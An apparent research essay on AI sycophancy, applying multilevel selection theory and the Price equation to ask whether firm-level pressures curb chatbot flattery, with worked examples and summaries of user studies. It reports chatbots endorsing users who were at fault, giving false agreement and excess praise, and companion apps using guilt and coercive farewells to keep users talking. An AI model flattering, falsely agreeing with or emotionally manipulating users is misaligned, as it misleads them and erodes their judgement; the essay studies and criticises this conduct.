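# Flattery, Engagement and Reputation: Whether Firm-Level Pressures Suppress AI Behaviour That Wins Single Conversations

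## What is the conflict between winning a conversation and keeping a reputation?

AI sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, through flattery, agreement or validation, at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Researchers have found it in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several other developers. Users often like sycophantic replies, and developers train their models partly on what users like. But developers also sell to organisations that need correct answers, are accountable to courts and regulators, and have reputations to protect. It is an open question whether these slower pressures on the firm hold back a behaviour that does well in single conversations. Biologists have studied a similar question for decades.

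A visitor to a public park found no bins, left some rubbish hanging on a tree branch and later asked Reddit whether that was wrong. The post appeared on r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where strangers vote on whether the poster was at fault. The most popular human answer was that the park has no bins because visitors should take their rubbish home. In the reply printed by The Decoder, OpenAI's model GPT-4o answered "No", called the visitor's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes this exchange and reports a test of 11 models on 2,000 posts in which Reddit's voters had found the poster in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

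The park visitor who wrote the post never saw GPT-4o's answer. If they had, they would probably have learned nothing about litter and thought well of ChatGPT, judging by the same researchers' experiments. The researchers had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got endorsement were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also said they were more likely to use the chatbot again.

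If the visitor gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up and the developer trains on such clicks, the next version of the model becomes a little more likely to answer in the same way. The firm gains at first because it keeps a user, but it later loses reputation with other people. O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*, retold the litter exchange for the Associated Press and named ChatGPT. A company thinking of buying the model for its staff might read that and wonder what the model would tell an employee who wants approval for a bad contract. With a candid reply, the visitor may leave annoyed, but the developer avoids the bad press.

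### Agreement, flattery and attachment

People use "sycophancy" for several behaviours that need not occur together. Agreement is the easiest to measure, because a factual claim is either true or false. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks the model for the answer. The model is agreeing sycophantically if it answers 6 when nobody has suggested a number but 5 when this user asks. If it also tells the user that they are brilliant, it is flattering them.

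The researchers then looked for the two behaviours in the models' internal activations. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over replies that showed it, subtracted the average over replies that did not, and treated the difference as a direction in the model's internal space. Adding a multiple of that direction while the model wrote a reply made the behaviour more frequent. Adding the agreement direction increased false agreement but hardly changed the amount of praise, and adding the praise direction did the opposite. The data were mostly simple sums and facts, but the separation also held in harder, multi-turn conversations. Training a model out of false agreement will therefore not necessarily stop it from praising users excessively. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy draw a similar line between "numerical" sycophancy, where the answer itself shifts towards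 the user's belief, and "verbal" sycophancy, which is the flattery and reassurance around the answer.

A model can also be too agreeable when there is no fact to check. Cheng and colleagues use the term "social sycophancy" for affirming a person's actions, perspective or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the reply contradicts the user's statement but affirms their actions. One cause is that the model has only the user's side of the story, and another is that users argue back. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier on roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked the company's model, Claude, what to do in their lives. The classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.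 The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. In a typical failure, Claude told someone that their partner was "definitely gaslighting" them, based only on that person's account. The classifier was itself a version of Claude, so the rates are less reliable than the differences between topics.

Flattery is praise beyond what the user has earned. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, express this as a quantity:

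excess praise = max(0, P − W)

Here P is the amount of praise in the reply and W is the amount that the situation warrants. W rises with the quality of what the user wrote, relative to what one would expect from that user, so enthusiasm over a correct sum is appropriate for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9% of its replies on moral reasoning and 0.3% of its replies on chemistry, so flattery seems to be more common where there is no definite answer to check against. The point at which praise becomes excessive is partly a matter of taste. The researchers asked two schoolteachers with decades of experience to label replies, and the teachers agreed only moderately with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less with the researchers.

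Flattery and agreement probably harm a firm in different ways. Anyone can spot gushing praise and make fun of it. Users have a much harder time noticing a false answer that matches what they already thought, and the damage appears only when somebody acts on it.

Emotional attachment builds up over many conversations and requires neither false agreement nor praise. For a companion chatbot, one that its maker designs or markets for friendship, romance or emotional support, attachment is a large part of what the customer pays for. In a general assistant, it can be a side effect of constant availability and a memory of earlier chats. A rater who scores one reply at a time will not see it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an over-flattering update to GPT-4o, describes emotional reliance as a separate line of research that was not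 yet part of its pre-release checks. The harm is also different. Cheng and colleagues worry that repeated use of AI may displace human relationships. When a dependent user comes to serious harm, the firm may also face a lawsuit.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts politeness, empathy and genuine agreement as sycophancy only when they compromise honest judgement or prevent needed correction. A doctor can be kind and still give the diagnosis. Warmth and sycophancy are harder to separate in language models. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford trained five models to write more warmly, and the warm versions made between 10 and 30 percentage points more errors on tasks such as giving medical advice, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy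 and increase sycophancy* reports that the warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce a user's false belief. Models that the team trained to be cold kept their accuracy, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors, not the retraining itself.

This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that advice affected people's judgement the same way whether its tone was warm or neutral. They changed the style of the advice but kept its content fixed, while the Oxford team trained for style and found that the content changed too. Training for a friendly tone can therefore produce more bad advice, even though a friendly tone adds little to the harm of a given piece of bad advice.

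### Replies, versions and firms

Selection requires variants that differ in success and a way for the more successful ones to be copied more often. AI development meets these conditions at more than one stage.

The earliest is post-training. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, the developer shapes its behaviour with examples and rewards. As OpenAI describes the process, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the developer scores them with reward signals. These scores make similar responses more or less likely. Some signals track whether a response is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The developer decides how much each signal counts, which strongly affects how the model behaves.

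Next, the developer chooses among candidate versions of the model. Staff try them out, run them through test questions and check them for safety. The company then runs an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing how the groups behave. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Most of these are measures of engagement, the measured use of a product, which includes ratings, conversation length and the share of users who come back daily or weekly. Training and testing together make up conversation-level selection, since both reinforce or release whatever users prefer in single conversations. People still make the final choice and can hold back a version that did well in its A/B test.

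Finally, firms compete with one another, gaining or losing customers, capital and legal permission to operate because of how their models behave. This firm-level selection is much slower than selection among replies or model updates. A training run scores enormous numbers of replies, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas a large AI company seldom goes out of business and a lawsuit can take years.

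In the March 2026 Marginal Revolution post *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, the economist Tyler Cowen described buyers' influence on AI models in evolutionary terms. A customer who picks one company's model over another's gives that company revenue to build the next one, so a model "reproduces" when it pleases its buyers. Cowen expects this to make models more useful but also more sycophantic, and considers both effects relatively benign. He contrasts this with mate choice, where a preference for unfaithful men can spread because sons inherit their fathers' habits, even though such men are bad for the women who choose them. He sees nothing comparable among AI consumers, and worries more about military buyers, who value obedience. The litter case makes this contrast seem too sharp, because a user who returns to a chatbot that has made them less willing to apologise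 is also spreading a trait that is bad for them.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

Biologists call a trait "cheating", without implying intent, when it benefits its carrier within a group but makes the group as a whole less successful. Cancer is the standard example. A cell that ignores the signals to stop dividing leaves more descendants than its neighbours, so its line spreads within the body. This harms the body, and when the body dies, the tumour almost always dies with it. Animals whose bodies kept such cells in check left more offspring, which inherited defences such as genes that make a damaged cell destroy itself and immune cells that kill many of the abnormal cells they meet. Biologists call these defences policing. Multilevel selection is the formal theory of such cases, where selection acts on individuals within groups and on the groups at the same time, sometimes in opposite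 directions.

Applied to AI, the hypothesis is that conversation-level selection favours flattery, agreement and attachment, while firm-level selection suppresses them. A flattering reply corresponds to the dividing cell, and the developer to the body. If the hypothesis is right, a developer whose models flatter should lose business customers (organisations that buy access to a model for their staff or their own products), or else be penalised in court or embarrassed in public. We should also expect developers to do their own policing, such as running tests for sycophancy that can block a release. The developers that depend most on business customers should have the most candid models.

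One rival view is that engagement is rewarded at the firm level too, so both levels favour the same behaviour. Cheng and colleagues lean towards this view, arguing that developers have little reason to curb a behaviour that brings people back, and that market forces alone are unlikely to fix it. Much would then depend on how a company makes its money. Anthropic argued in *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026) that advertising would give it an incentive to maximize how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic was promoting an ad-free product at the time, but the incentive it describes is real. If the rival view is right, the firms with the most flattering consumer products should keep their users and grow.

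According to the other rival view, flattery does harm firms, but the harm comes too late or is too small to matter. A developer can ship several versions before the first lawsuit reaches a verdict, and it may lose few subscribers after a bad week in the press. If this view is right, we would expect firms to reduce flattery after scandals and return to it once public attention fades.

There is also a difficulty with reputation itself. A firm protects its reputation by looking reliable, which is not quite the same as being reliable. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, work through a mathematical model of this. A company advertises how precise its AI is, and a user with a question in her own field does not know whether the claim holds there. She starts from a belief μ₀. An honest answer moves away from that belief towards the AI's evidence s:

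answer = μ₀ + β(s − μ₀)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the AI's precision, so a more precise AI gives bolder answers. If the AI is weaker in her field than advertised, and she checks every answer equally often, the company does best by exaggerating. It pushes answers away from what she believes so that they seem to come from a more precise system. More checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it.

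The result reverses if she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones. Because answers close to her belief are then less likely to be checked, the best policy is to shade at least some answers towards it. This produces agreement even though nobody rewards agreement itself. The model takes the user's checking habits as given and assumes that a check reveals the exact truth, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does. Still, it undercuts the assumption that a company protecting its reputation will always want a candid AI, since that depends on customers also checking the answers they like.

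The lower half of the hypothesis is also in dispute. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions, some after chatting with an ordinary, mildly sycophantic AI and some after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less keen to use it again. The researchers also found no rise in sycophancy over time across 102 other models from 17 companies. Cheng and colleagues had compared endorsement with outright disapproval, so both results can be true. People may prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that opposes them, but not want more validation than they already get. In that case, conversation-level selection would increase sycophancy only up to a certain level, and firm-level pressure would be working against a stable level of sycophancy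 rather than a rising one.

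## How can a trait spread inside every group and still decline overall?

A trait can become more common inside every group and still become rarer overall if the groups with the least of it grow fastest. University admissions can show the same effect. Suppose 90 women and 10 men apply to a department that accepts 30% of its applicants, while 10 women and 90 men apply to one that accepts 60%. Neither department favours men, yet 57 of the 100 men get in and only 33 of the 100 women, because most of the women applied to the department that rejects more people. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson used it in their 1998 book *Unto Others* to explain how animals could evolve altruism, which in biology means behaviour that leaves an animal with fewer offspring and others with more.

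Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, reproduces the figures from their simplest model. There are two groups of 100 animals, and altruists make up 20% of one and 80% of the other. Without altruism, every animal would have 10 offspring. Each altruist has one fewer, and its help adds five offspring in total, spread evenly over the other 99 members of its group. Selfish animals receive help without giving any, so they average more offspring than the altruists in their group, with 11.01 against 9.96 in the mostly selfish group and 14.04 against 12.99 in the mostly altruistic one.

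The selfish share therefore rises in both groups, from 80% to 81.6% and from 20% to 21.3%. But the mostly altruistic group has 1,320 offspring and the mostly selfish group has 1,080, so the selfish share across both groups falls from 50% to 48.4%. Biologists call this kind of selfishness cheating, and the hypothesis about AI is that flattery behaves the same way.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s, the geneticist George Price found a way to split evolutionary change into a part due to differences between groups and a part due to differences within them. When offspring have exactly the same trait as their parents, his equation is:

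w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

In words, mean fitness times the change in the trait equals the covariance between groups plus the average covariance within groups.

The small letters refer to individuals. An individual's fitness, w, is the number of offspring it leaves, and its trait value is z. The population averages are w̄ and z̄. If individuals either have the trait or lack it, z is 1 or 0, and z̄ is the share that have it. Δz̄ is the change in that share from one generation to the next.

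The capital letters refer to groups. Z is the share of a group's members that have the trait, and W is the average number of offspring per member of that group. Cov, or covariance, measures whether two quantities go up and down together. Cov(W, Z) multiplies each group's difference from the average W by its difference from the average Z, then averages the products. The result is negative if groups with more of the trait leave fewer offspring per member. Cov(w, z) is the same calculation among the members of one group. E is the average over all groups, weighted by group size.

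*The Price Equation Program* derives the equation by applying the same reasoning twice, first to the groups and then to the members of each group. The population can change because some groups outgrow others, which gives Cov(W, Z), or because the groups change internally, which gives the average of W × ΔZ. If copying is faithful, a group's make-up can change only because some members leave more offspring than others, so W × ΔZ equals Cov(w, z) for that group. Substituting this into the first result gives the equation above. Where offspring differ from their parents, for example through mutation, the equation needs a further term.

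The derivation does not involve genes, so economists can use the equation too. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies it to companies, with human employees and AI agents as the members of each group. Harré points out that the equation consists only of covariances and so requires no assumptions about causes. This makes it very general, but a negative covariance between groups therefore does not explain why some groups did badly.

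### A worked example with two firms

Two hypothetical AI firms, A and B, each have 100 model variants. A variant might be a candidate version of a model, or a habit of replying that the developer can keep or drop. In firm A, 80 variants flatter users, and in firm B, 20 do. The rest are plain. Users like flattery, so each firm makes 1.2 copies of a flattering variant for every copy of a plain one.

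Flattery also loses the firm business. A firm's output is its number of copies multiplied by 1 − c × (its flattering share), where c is the strength of the penalty. At c = 0.5, a firm whose variants all flattered would lose half its output, while firm A keeps 60% and firm B keeps 90%.

| At c = 0.5 | Firm A | Firm B | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering share at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
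| Flattering variants afterwards | 57.6 | 21.6 | 79.2 |
| Plain variants afterwards | 12.0 | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| Flattering share afterwards | 82.8% | 23.1% | 48.5% |

Flattery has spread inside both firms and declined overall. The Price equation gives the size of the within-firm and between-firm effects. The average variant leaves 0.696 copies in firm A and 0.936 in firm B, so mean fitness is 0.816. Firm A's fitness is 0.12 below the mean and its flattering share is 0.3 above average, while firm B's fitness is 0.12 above the mean and its flattering share is 0.3 below average. Multiplying the two deviations gives −0.036 for each firm, so the between-firm term, which is the average of these products, is also −0.036.

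Inside a firm, the covariance is the flattering share times the plain share times the difference in copies left by the two variants. In firm A, a flattering variant leaves 0.72 copies and a plain one 0.60, so the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.0192. In firm B, it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.0288. The within-firm term is the average of the two, +0.024. Adding the between-firm term of −0.036 gives −0.012. Dividing by the mean fitness of 0.816 shows that the overall flattering share falls by about 1.5 percentage points, from 50% to 48.5%.

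With a weaker penalty of c = 0.2, the between-firm term shrinks to −0.0036 while the within-firm term rises to +0.0288, and flattery increases to 52.6%. The two terms cancel at c ≈ 0.40. All these numbers are invented. Only proportions matter, so tripling both firms' output would leave every share the same.

With no penalty, the between-firm term is positive, at +0.018. Firm A then outgrows firm B only because it has more of the variants that users like, even though nothing rewards or punishes the firms themselves. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies, warn that the equation's between-group term may not measure group selection alone, because selection among individuals can contribute to differences between groups. They mention contextual analysis as an alternative, which tests whether a group's make-up affects its members' success once each member's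 own trait is taken into account.

The penalty on firm A must first cancel this head start. Below c ≈ 0.17, the more flattering firm grows faster, and selection favours flattery both within and between firms, much as in the rival view that engagement is profitable for firms too. Between about 0.17 and 0.40, the more flattering firm grows more slowly, but flattery still spreads. A firm could therefore lose business because of flattery while flattery became more common in the industry.

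### When the higher level wins

If both firms start with 50% flattering variants, flattery rises to 54.5% in each, whatever the penalty, as long as they still have some output. A harsher penalty shrinks both firms equally, so it doesn't change the proportions. Selection between groups can act only on differences between them, and the table below shows how quickly it weakens as the groups become more alike. The last column uses a smaller copying advantage, which matters for policing.

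| Flattering share at the start (A and B) | Break-even c with 1.2 copies per plain copy | Break-even c with 1.05 copies per plain copy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 60% and 40% | none up to 1 | 0.76 |
| 50% and 50% | none | none |

At c = 1, a firm whose variants all flattered would produce nothing. Even with this penalty, flattery still rises overall when the firms start at 60% and 40% and flattering variants get 1.2 copies. If all the large developers' models flatter about equally, a business customer who leaves one of them in annoyance has no more candid alternative, so the departure hurts the firm but does little to reduce flattery.

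Differences between groups can also shrink over time. Suppose the two firms in the main example stay separate and repeat the same process at c = 0.5. The overall share of flattery falls for three rounds, to 46.6%, then starts to climb and passes 50% in the seventh. By then firm B has outgrown firm A by being more candid. Firm A is only about a tenth of the total, so its further decline has little effect on the overall share, while flattery in firm B has grown from 20% to 47%.

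Sober and Wilson avoid this outcome by having the groups merge from time to time and split into new ones, which must again have uneven shares of altruists. Jones, Meynell and colleagues (2023), in *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance*, explain why random mixing is a problem. If every new group is a random draw from one common pool, each will have about the same share of altruists, apart from chance differences. Selection between groups then has almost no variation to act on. Altruism that is a net loss to the altruist can spread only if altruists end up together more often than they would by chance. Something similar would happen among AI firms if new developers copied the methods of the most candid existing firm and ignored those of the others. Copying whatever was popular with users would make the firms more alike.

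The result also depends on how often the penalty arrives, which in the example is once per round of copying. If each firm copies its variants twice before the penalty, the flattering ones multiply by 1.44 relative to the plain ones. With the penalty still based on the starting shares, c = 0.5 no longer reduces flattery overall, and flattery rises to 53.1%. The break-even value of c increases from 0.40 to 0.67. With five rounds of copying per penalty, flattery rises even at c = 1. AI developers are in a similar position when they release several updates during one lawsuit.

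Biologists raised similar doubts about group selection in the 1960s. As Martins and Nomura recount, biologists had fairly often explained traits by the good of the group or the species until George Williams and John Maynard Smith criticised such explanations. Williams argued that selection among individuals could explain the same traits more simply. Maynard Smith's models suggested that group selection needs restrictive conditions, such as small groups, little migration, close relatedness within groups, and whole groups that die out or reproduce at different rates. Otherwise selfish individuals would invade altruistic groups, and selection within groups would usually be the stronger force. Migration between groups roughly corresponds to firms copying each other's popular features.

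### Policing

The remaining way for selection at the higher level to prevail is to reduce the advantage of cheating within the group. In a honeybee colony, workers can lay unfertilised eggs that would develop into males, but other workers usually eat them. A worker therefore gains little by laying eggs, and few do. Besides the defences against cancer described earlier, an animal's body is protected by growing from a single fertilised egg. Its cells start out genetically identical, so it makes no genetic difference which of them leaves more descendants. Mutations later create differences, so the body still needs those defences.

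Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, proves that natural selection raises groups' average fitness by an amount equal to the genetic variance in group fitness when, and only when, there is no selection inside groups. Because variance is never negative, natural selection cannot lower the groups' average fitness under that condition. Once members compete within groups, it may favour traits that make the groups less successful. Gardner concludes that groups will look as if designed for their own success only where something, such as genetic identity or the repression of competition, almost completely eliminates selection inside them.

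This is a higher standard than in the worked example, where a single trait only had to become rarer. There, policing that is far from complete can still make flattery decline overall. If it reduces the flattering variants' advantage from 1.2 copies to 1.05, the break-even penalty drops from 0.40 to 0.13. At c = 0.2, flattery then falls to 49.2% instead of rising to 52.6%. An AI developer could get a similar effect by giving users' ratings less weight in training, or by holding back versions that fail a test for sycophancy. When the two firms start out identical, though, partial policing only slows the rise, and the firms must remove the whole advantage to stop it.

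### Hens that kill each other

Commercial egg producers keep hens together in cages, where the birds may peck one another to death. Farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982, the geneticist William Muir began to breed White Leghorn hens that could live together without such pecking. He gave each family of hens, all daughters of the same father, its own cage, and selected or rejected the whole family according to how it did as a group. A hen therefore couldn't improve her own chance of being selected by harming her cage-mates.

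*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports that annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Unselected hens of the same generation that were housed alone, where no other hen could peck them, had a mortality of 9.1%. Average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, both because more hens survived to lay and because the rate of laying rose from 52% to 68% per day. Most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation, and Muir suggested that beak-trimming might no longer be necessary.

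Muir and others also tried the more usual method of breeding from the best individual birds. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports that survival got worse, even though the hens came from the same original population. The birds pecked each other's feathers extensively, more of them died from cannibalism, and annual production fell. A hen's productivity can come partly at her cage-mates' expense, so choosing the most productive individuals can mean choosing the ones that do the most harm. A developer that judges each reply only by the user's rating takes a similar risk.

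The experiment worked partly because hens affect each other so much. *The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits* estimates that the genes of a hen's cage-mates account for 33% to 76% of the heritable variation in how long she survives. A breeder who looks only at individual records cannot select for those effects directly. Group selection has also worked in flour beetles. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, selecting whole groups could either raise or lower the beetles' population size, even though the experimenter had put the groups together at random. Selecting individual beetles did not work. Random groups still differ a little by chance, and those differences were enough for group selection to have an effect.

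Related groups are usually better, as a later experiment on quail found. Muir and colleagues bred Japanese quail for their weight at 43 days and kept them in cages of 16. Some cages held birds with the same father, and others held unrelated birds. The researchers ranked each bird by its relatives' weights as well as its own, so where relatives shared a cage, the ranking also reflected how well the whole cage did. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of breeding in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones.

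The researchers calculated from the quail data that a breeder could get close to the best possible result by giving group performance only 20% of the weight in each decision. If something similar holds for AI, developers would not need to ignore what individual users like. But a breeder applies the group criterion in every generation, whereas a court or a disappointed customer affects a developer only occasionally.

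A harmful trait can take over a population that has no other groups to compete with, even when the harm is obvious. Jones and colleagues simulated a population of microbes in which altruistic cells improve the environment for everyone but take up food 2% more slowly than selfish cells. With very little food available, an all-altruistic population had about 100 cells and an all-selfish one about 16. A selfish takeover was still about twice as likely as an altruistic one. With ten times as much food, it was about 2,400 times as likely, because chance plays a smaller part in larger populations and even a 2% advantage in feeding becomes hard to overcome. The selfish cells leave a much smaller population, but there is no healthier one to replace it.

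### Counting members or counting groups

So far, we have measured a group's success by how many members it produces, but we can also count the new groups it produces. Suppose one AI firm grows from 100 variants to 300. Another stays at 100, but its former employees start two companies that copy its models, each with 50 variants. The first firm did better by number of members, with 300 variants against 200 across the second firm and its two offshoots, but the second did better by number of new groups, with two against none.

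Biologists call these approaches multilevel selection 1 and multilevel selection 2. The first measures how common a trait becomes among individuals, and groups matter because they affect how well their members do. The second measures how common each type of group becomes, so groups must differ in how often they split, die out or give rise to new ones. Gardner argues that the distinction disappears when one measures success in terms of genes. Martins and Nomura still find it useful for clarifying what is changing.

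The worked example and Sober and Wilson's model both count members. Gildenhuys objects that Sober and Wilson's groups do not reproduce, since they dissolve into a common pool after each round. He also notes that their calculation includes no figure for group fitness, only the offspring of altruists and of selfish animals in each group. He thinks the composition of the group explains the outcome without any separate force of group selection, because an altruist does well when most of its neighbours are altruists. This is a disagreement about what to call the process, since the selfish share falls to 48.4% on either account.

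For AI firms, the evidence to look for depends on what is counted. Selection through firms opening and closing would be very slow, but firms gain and lose customers all the time, which could change how common flattery is without any firm closing. It is disputed whether developers and their models fit the theory's assumptions, but the example shows what to measure: how much firms differ in flattery, how much business they lose because of it, and how strongly users favour it.

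## Do users reward flattery, agreement and attachment?

How much people favour a flattering reply depends on the alternative, and emotional appeals can keep them talking without making the conversation more enjoyable.

### Taking the user's side

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on quarrels, with 2,405 participants in the United States. They reported two of the experiments in October 2025 and published the full results in *Science* in March 2026. In two of the three, people imagined that they were the person at fault in a dispute taken from r/AmITheAsshole, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what that person had done. In the other, described earlier, 800 people discussed real quarrels of their own in conversations of eight turns.

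Endorsement made people surer that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and by 25% in the real ones, where the difference was about one point on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or make amends fell by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. The effects may have been smaller for real quarrels because people had already made up their minds about them. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

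People nevertheless thought better of the chatbot that endorsed them. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. In the real quarrels, the difference in intention to return was 0.61 points out of seven. These preferences did not differ significantly by personality type, demographic group or level of experience with AI.

Trust rose too, by 6% to 9%, including trust in the AI's integrity as well as its competence. Participants often described the endorsing AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Agreement therefore improved the AI's reputation with the person it agreed with, at least at first. A firm that relied on such users to judge its model's honesty would have no reason to make the model more candid.

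In one of the experiments, the researchers also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written every reply. Participants were 0.67 points more willing to return to an adviser presented as human, but endorsement made a larger difference, of 0.96 points. Those told that the reply came from an AI were no less likely to be swayed by it.

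These figures compare endorsement with disapproval, with no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval. A developer therefore cannot conclude that making its current model slightly more candid would cause a 13% drop on any measure.

### More flattery than usual

Conlon and Schwardmann made a comparison closer to that decision. Each of their 1,510 participants faced ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill or deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. On each task, they first said which way they were leaning. They then decided some tasks alone, and others after talking for a few minutes with either the ordinary chatbot or the more sycophantic one, which had instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning.

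Of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, and for the more sycophantic version the figure was 77%. One would expect such advice to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. To test this, the researchers compared people who were leaning towards a higher number, such as a larger gift, with people who were leaning towards a lower one:

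change in the gap = β₁ − β₂

Here β₁ is the average effect of the chat on the final choices of people leaning high, and β₂ is the same average effect for people leaning low. Both are measured in standard deviations of the choices people made without AI. A positive result means the chat moved the two groups' choices further apart.

For the ordinary chatbot, β₁ was −0.113 and β₂ was +0.103, so the gap shrank by 0.216 standard deviations. The gap was 1.03 standard deviations without a chat, so talking to the ordinary chatbot removed about a fifth of it. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged. Before seeing the results, 82% of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields predicted that a sycophantic AI would widen the gap. The ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer.

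The researchers think that people learned something from the AI and allowed for its bias. Choices converged more when the AI raised more opposing points or stated more facts, and among people who used AI at least weekly. These correlations support the researchers' explanation but do not prove it. They also fit with the finding that choices did not converge with the more sycophantic version, since nobody could have been used to a chatbot that slanted its advice so heavily.

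Even if ordinary AI advice is harmless on average, users might still push the market towards worse advice. The researchers looked for this partly by asking participants, after each chat, to rate it and choose whether to have the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect, which gave everyone a small reason to answer honestly.

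Participants slightly disliked the extra sycophancy. It lowered their ratings of usefulness by 0.07 points out of five and of enjoyment by 0.03. It also lowered the share who wanted the same chatbot again by 1.5 percentage points, from about 65%, though this last result was only marginally significant. The underlying model mattered more. GPT-5.2 scored 0.18 points higher than the older GPT-4o for usefulness, and people were over five percentage points more likely to want it again. A firm could therefore gain more from these users by improving its model than by changing how much the model flatters them.

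Users could also harm themselves by turning to AI for the wrong decisions. Before each decision, participants said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or save the conversation for a later task. They asked for AI more often on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often on moral ones. The gap shrank at least as much on tasks where they wanted AI as on tasks where they did not, so the researchers found no sign that people sought advice where it would mislead them.

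The two sets of experiments are also hardest to compare on moral questions, because someone describing a quarrel with a friend may want to hear that they behaved well, while someone estimating a tax bill has little pride at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm in cases like the quarrel. Their results still cast doubt on the assumption, in the worked example with two firms, that flattering variants receive 1.2 copies for every copy a plain variant receives, however common flattery already is.

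### Saying goodbye to a companion

People who use companion chatbots often say goodbye before they leave, and the app can then try to change their minds. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond. They ran 200 conversations per app, in which GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and classified the ones they considered manipulative.

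The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. It was zero for Flourish, a wellness app that was run by a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras. Flourish's result fits the idea that a firm's business model affects how its chatbot behaves, but one app is weak evidence. Advertising cannot explain the differences, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts.

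To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on the apps' replies. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar farewell from a fictional app and rated, on 100-point scales, whether they would stop using it and whether the company should be liable or deserved to be sued. The table shows results from both experiments.

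| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Would stop using the app | Company is liable | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 58 | 17 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 64 | 17 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 66* | 16 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60* | 61 | 20 |
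| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70* | 76* | 31* |
| Grabs the user's arm, in the story | 1.59 | 63 | 74* | 76* | 37* |

An asterisk marks a rating significantly higher than for the ordinary goodbye. All five tactics significantly increased both messages and time.

The needy and coercive messages kept people talking a little longer but made them much more inclined to quit the app and blame the company. The hint that the chatbot had "one more thing" to say kept people talking longest. People rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye, but the researchers found no significant penalty for it on any measure, including willingness to criticise the app to others.

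A firm that responded to customer pressure by dropping the messages users complained about would therefore keep the one that worked best, and its app would become less offensive but no less manipulative.

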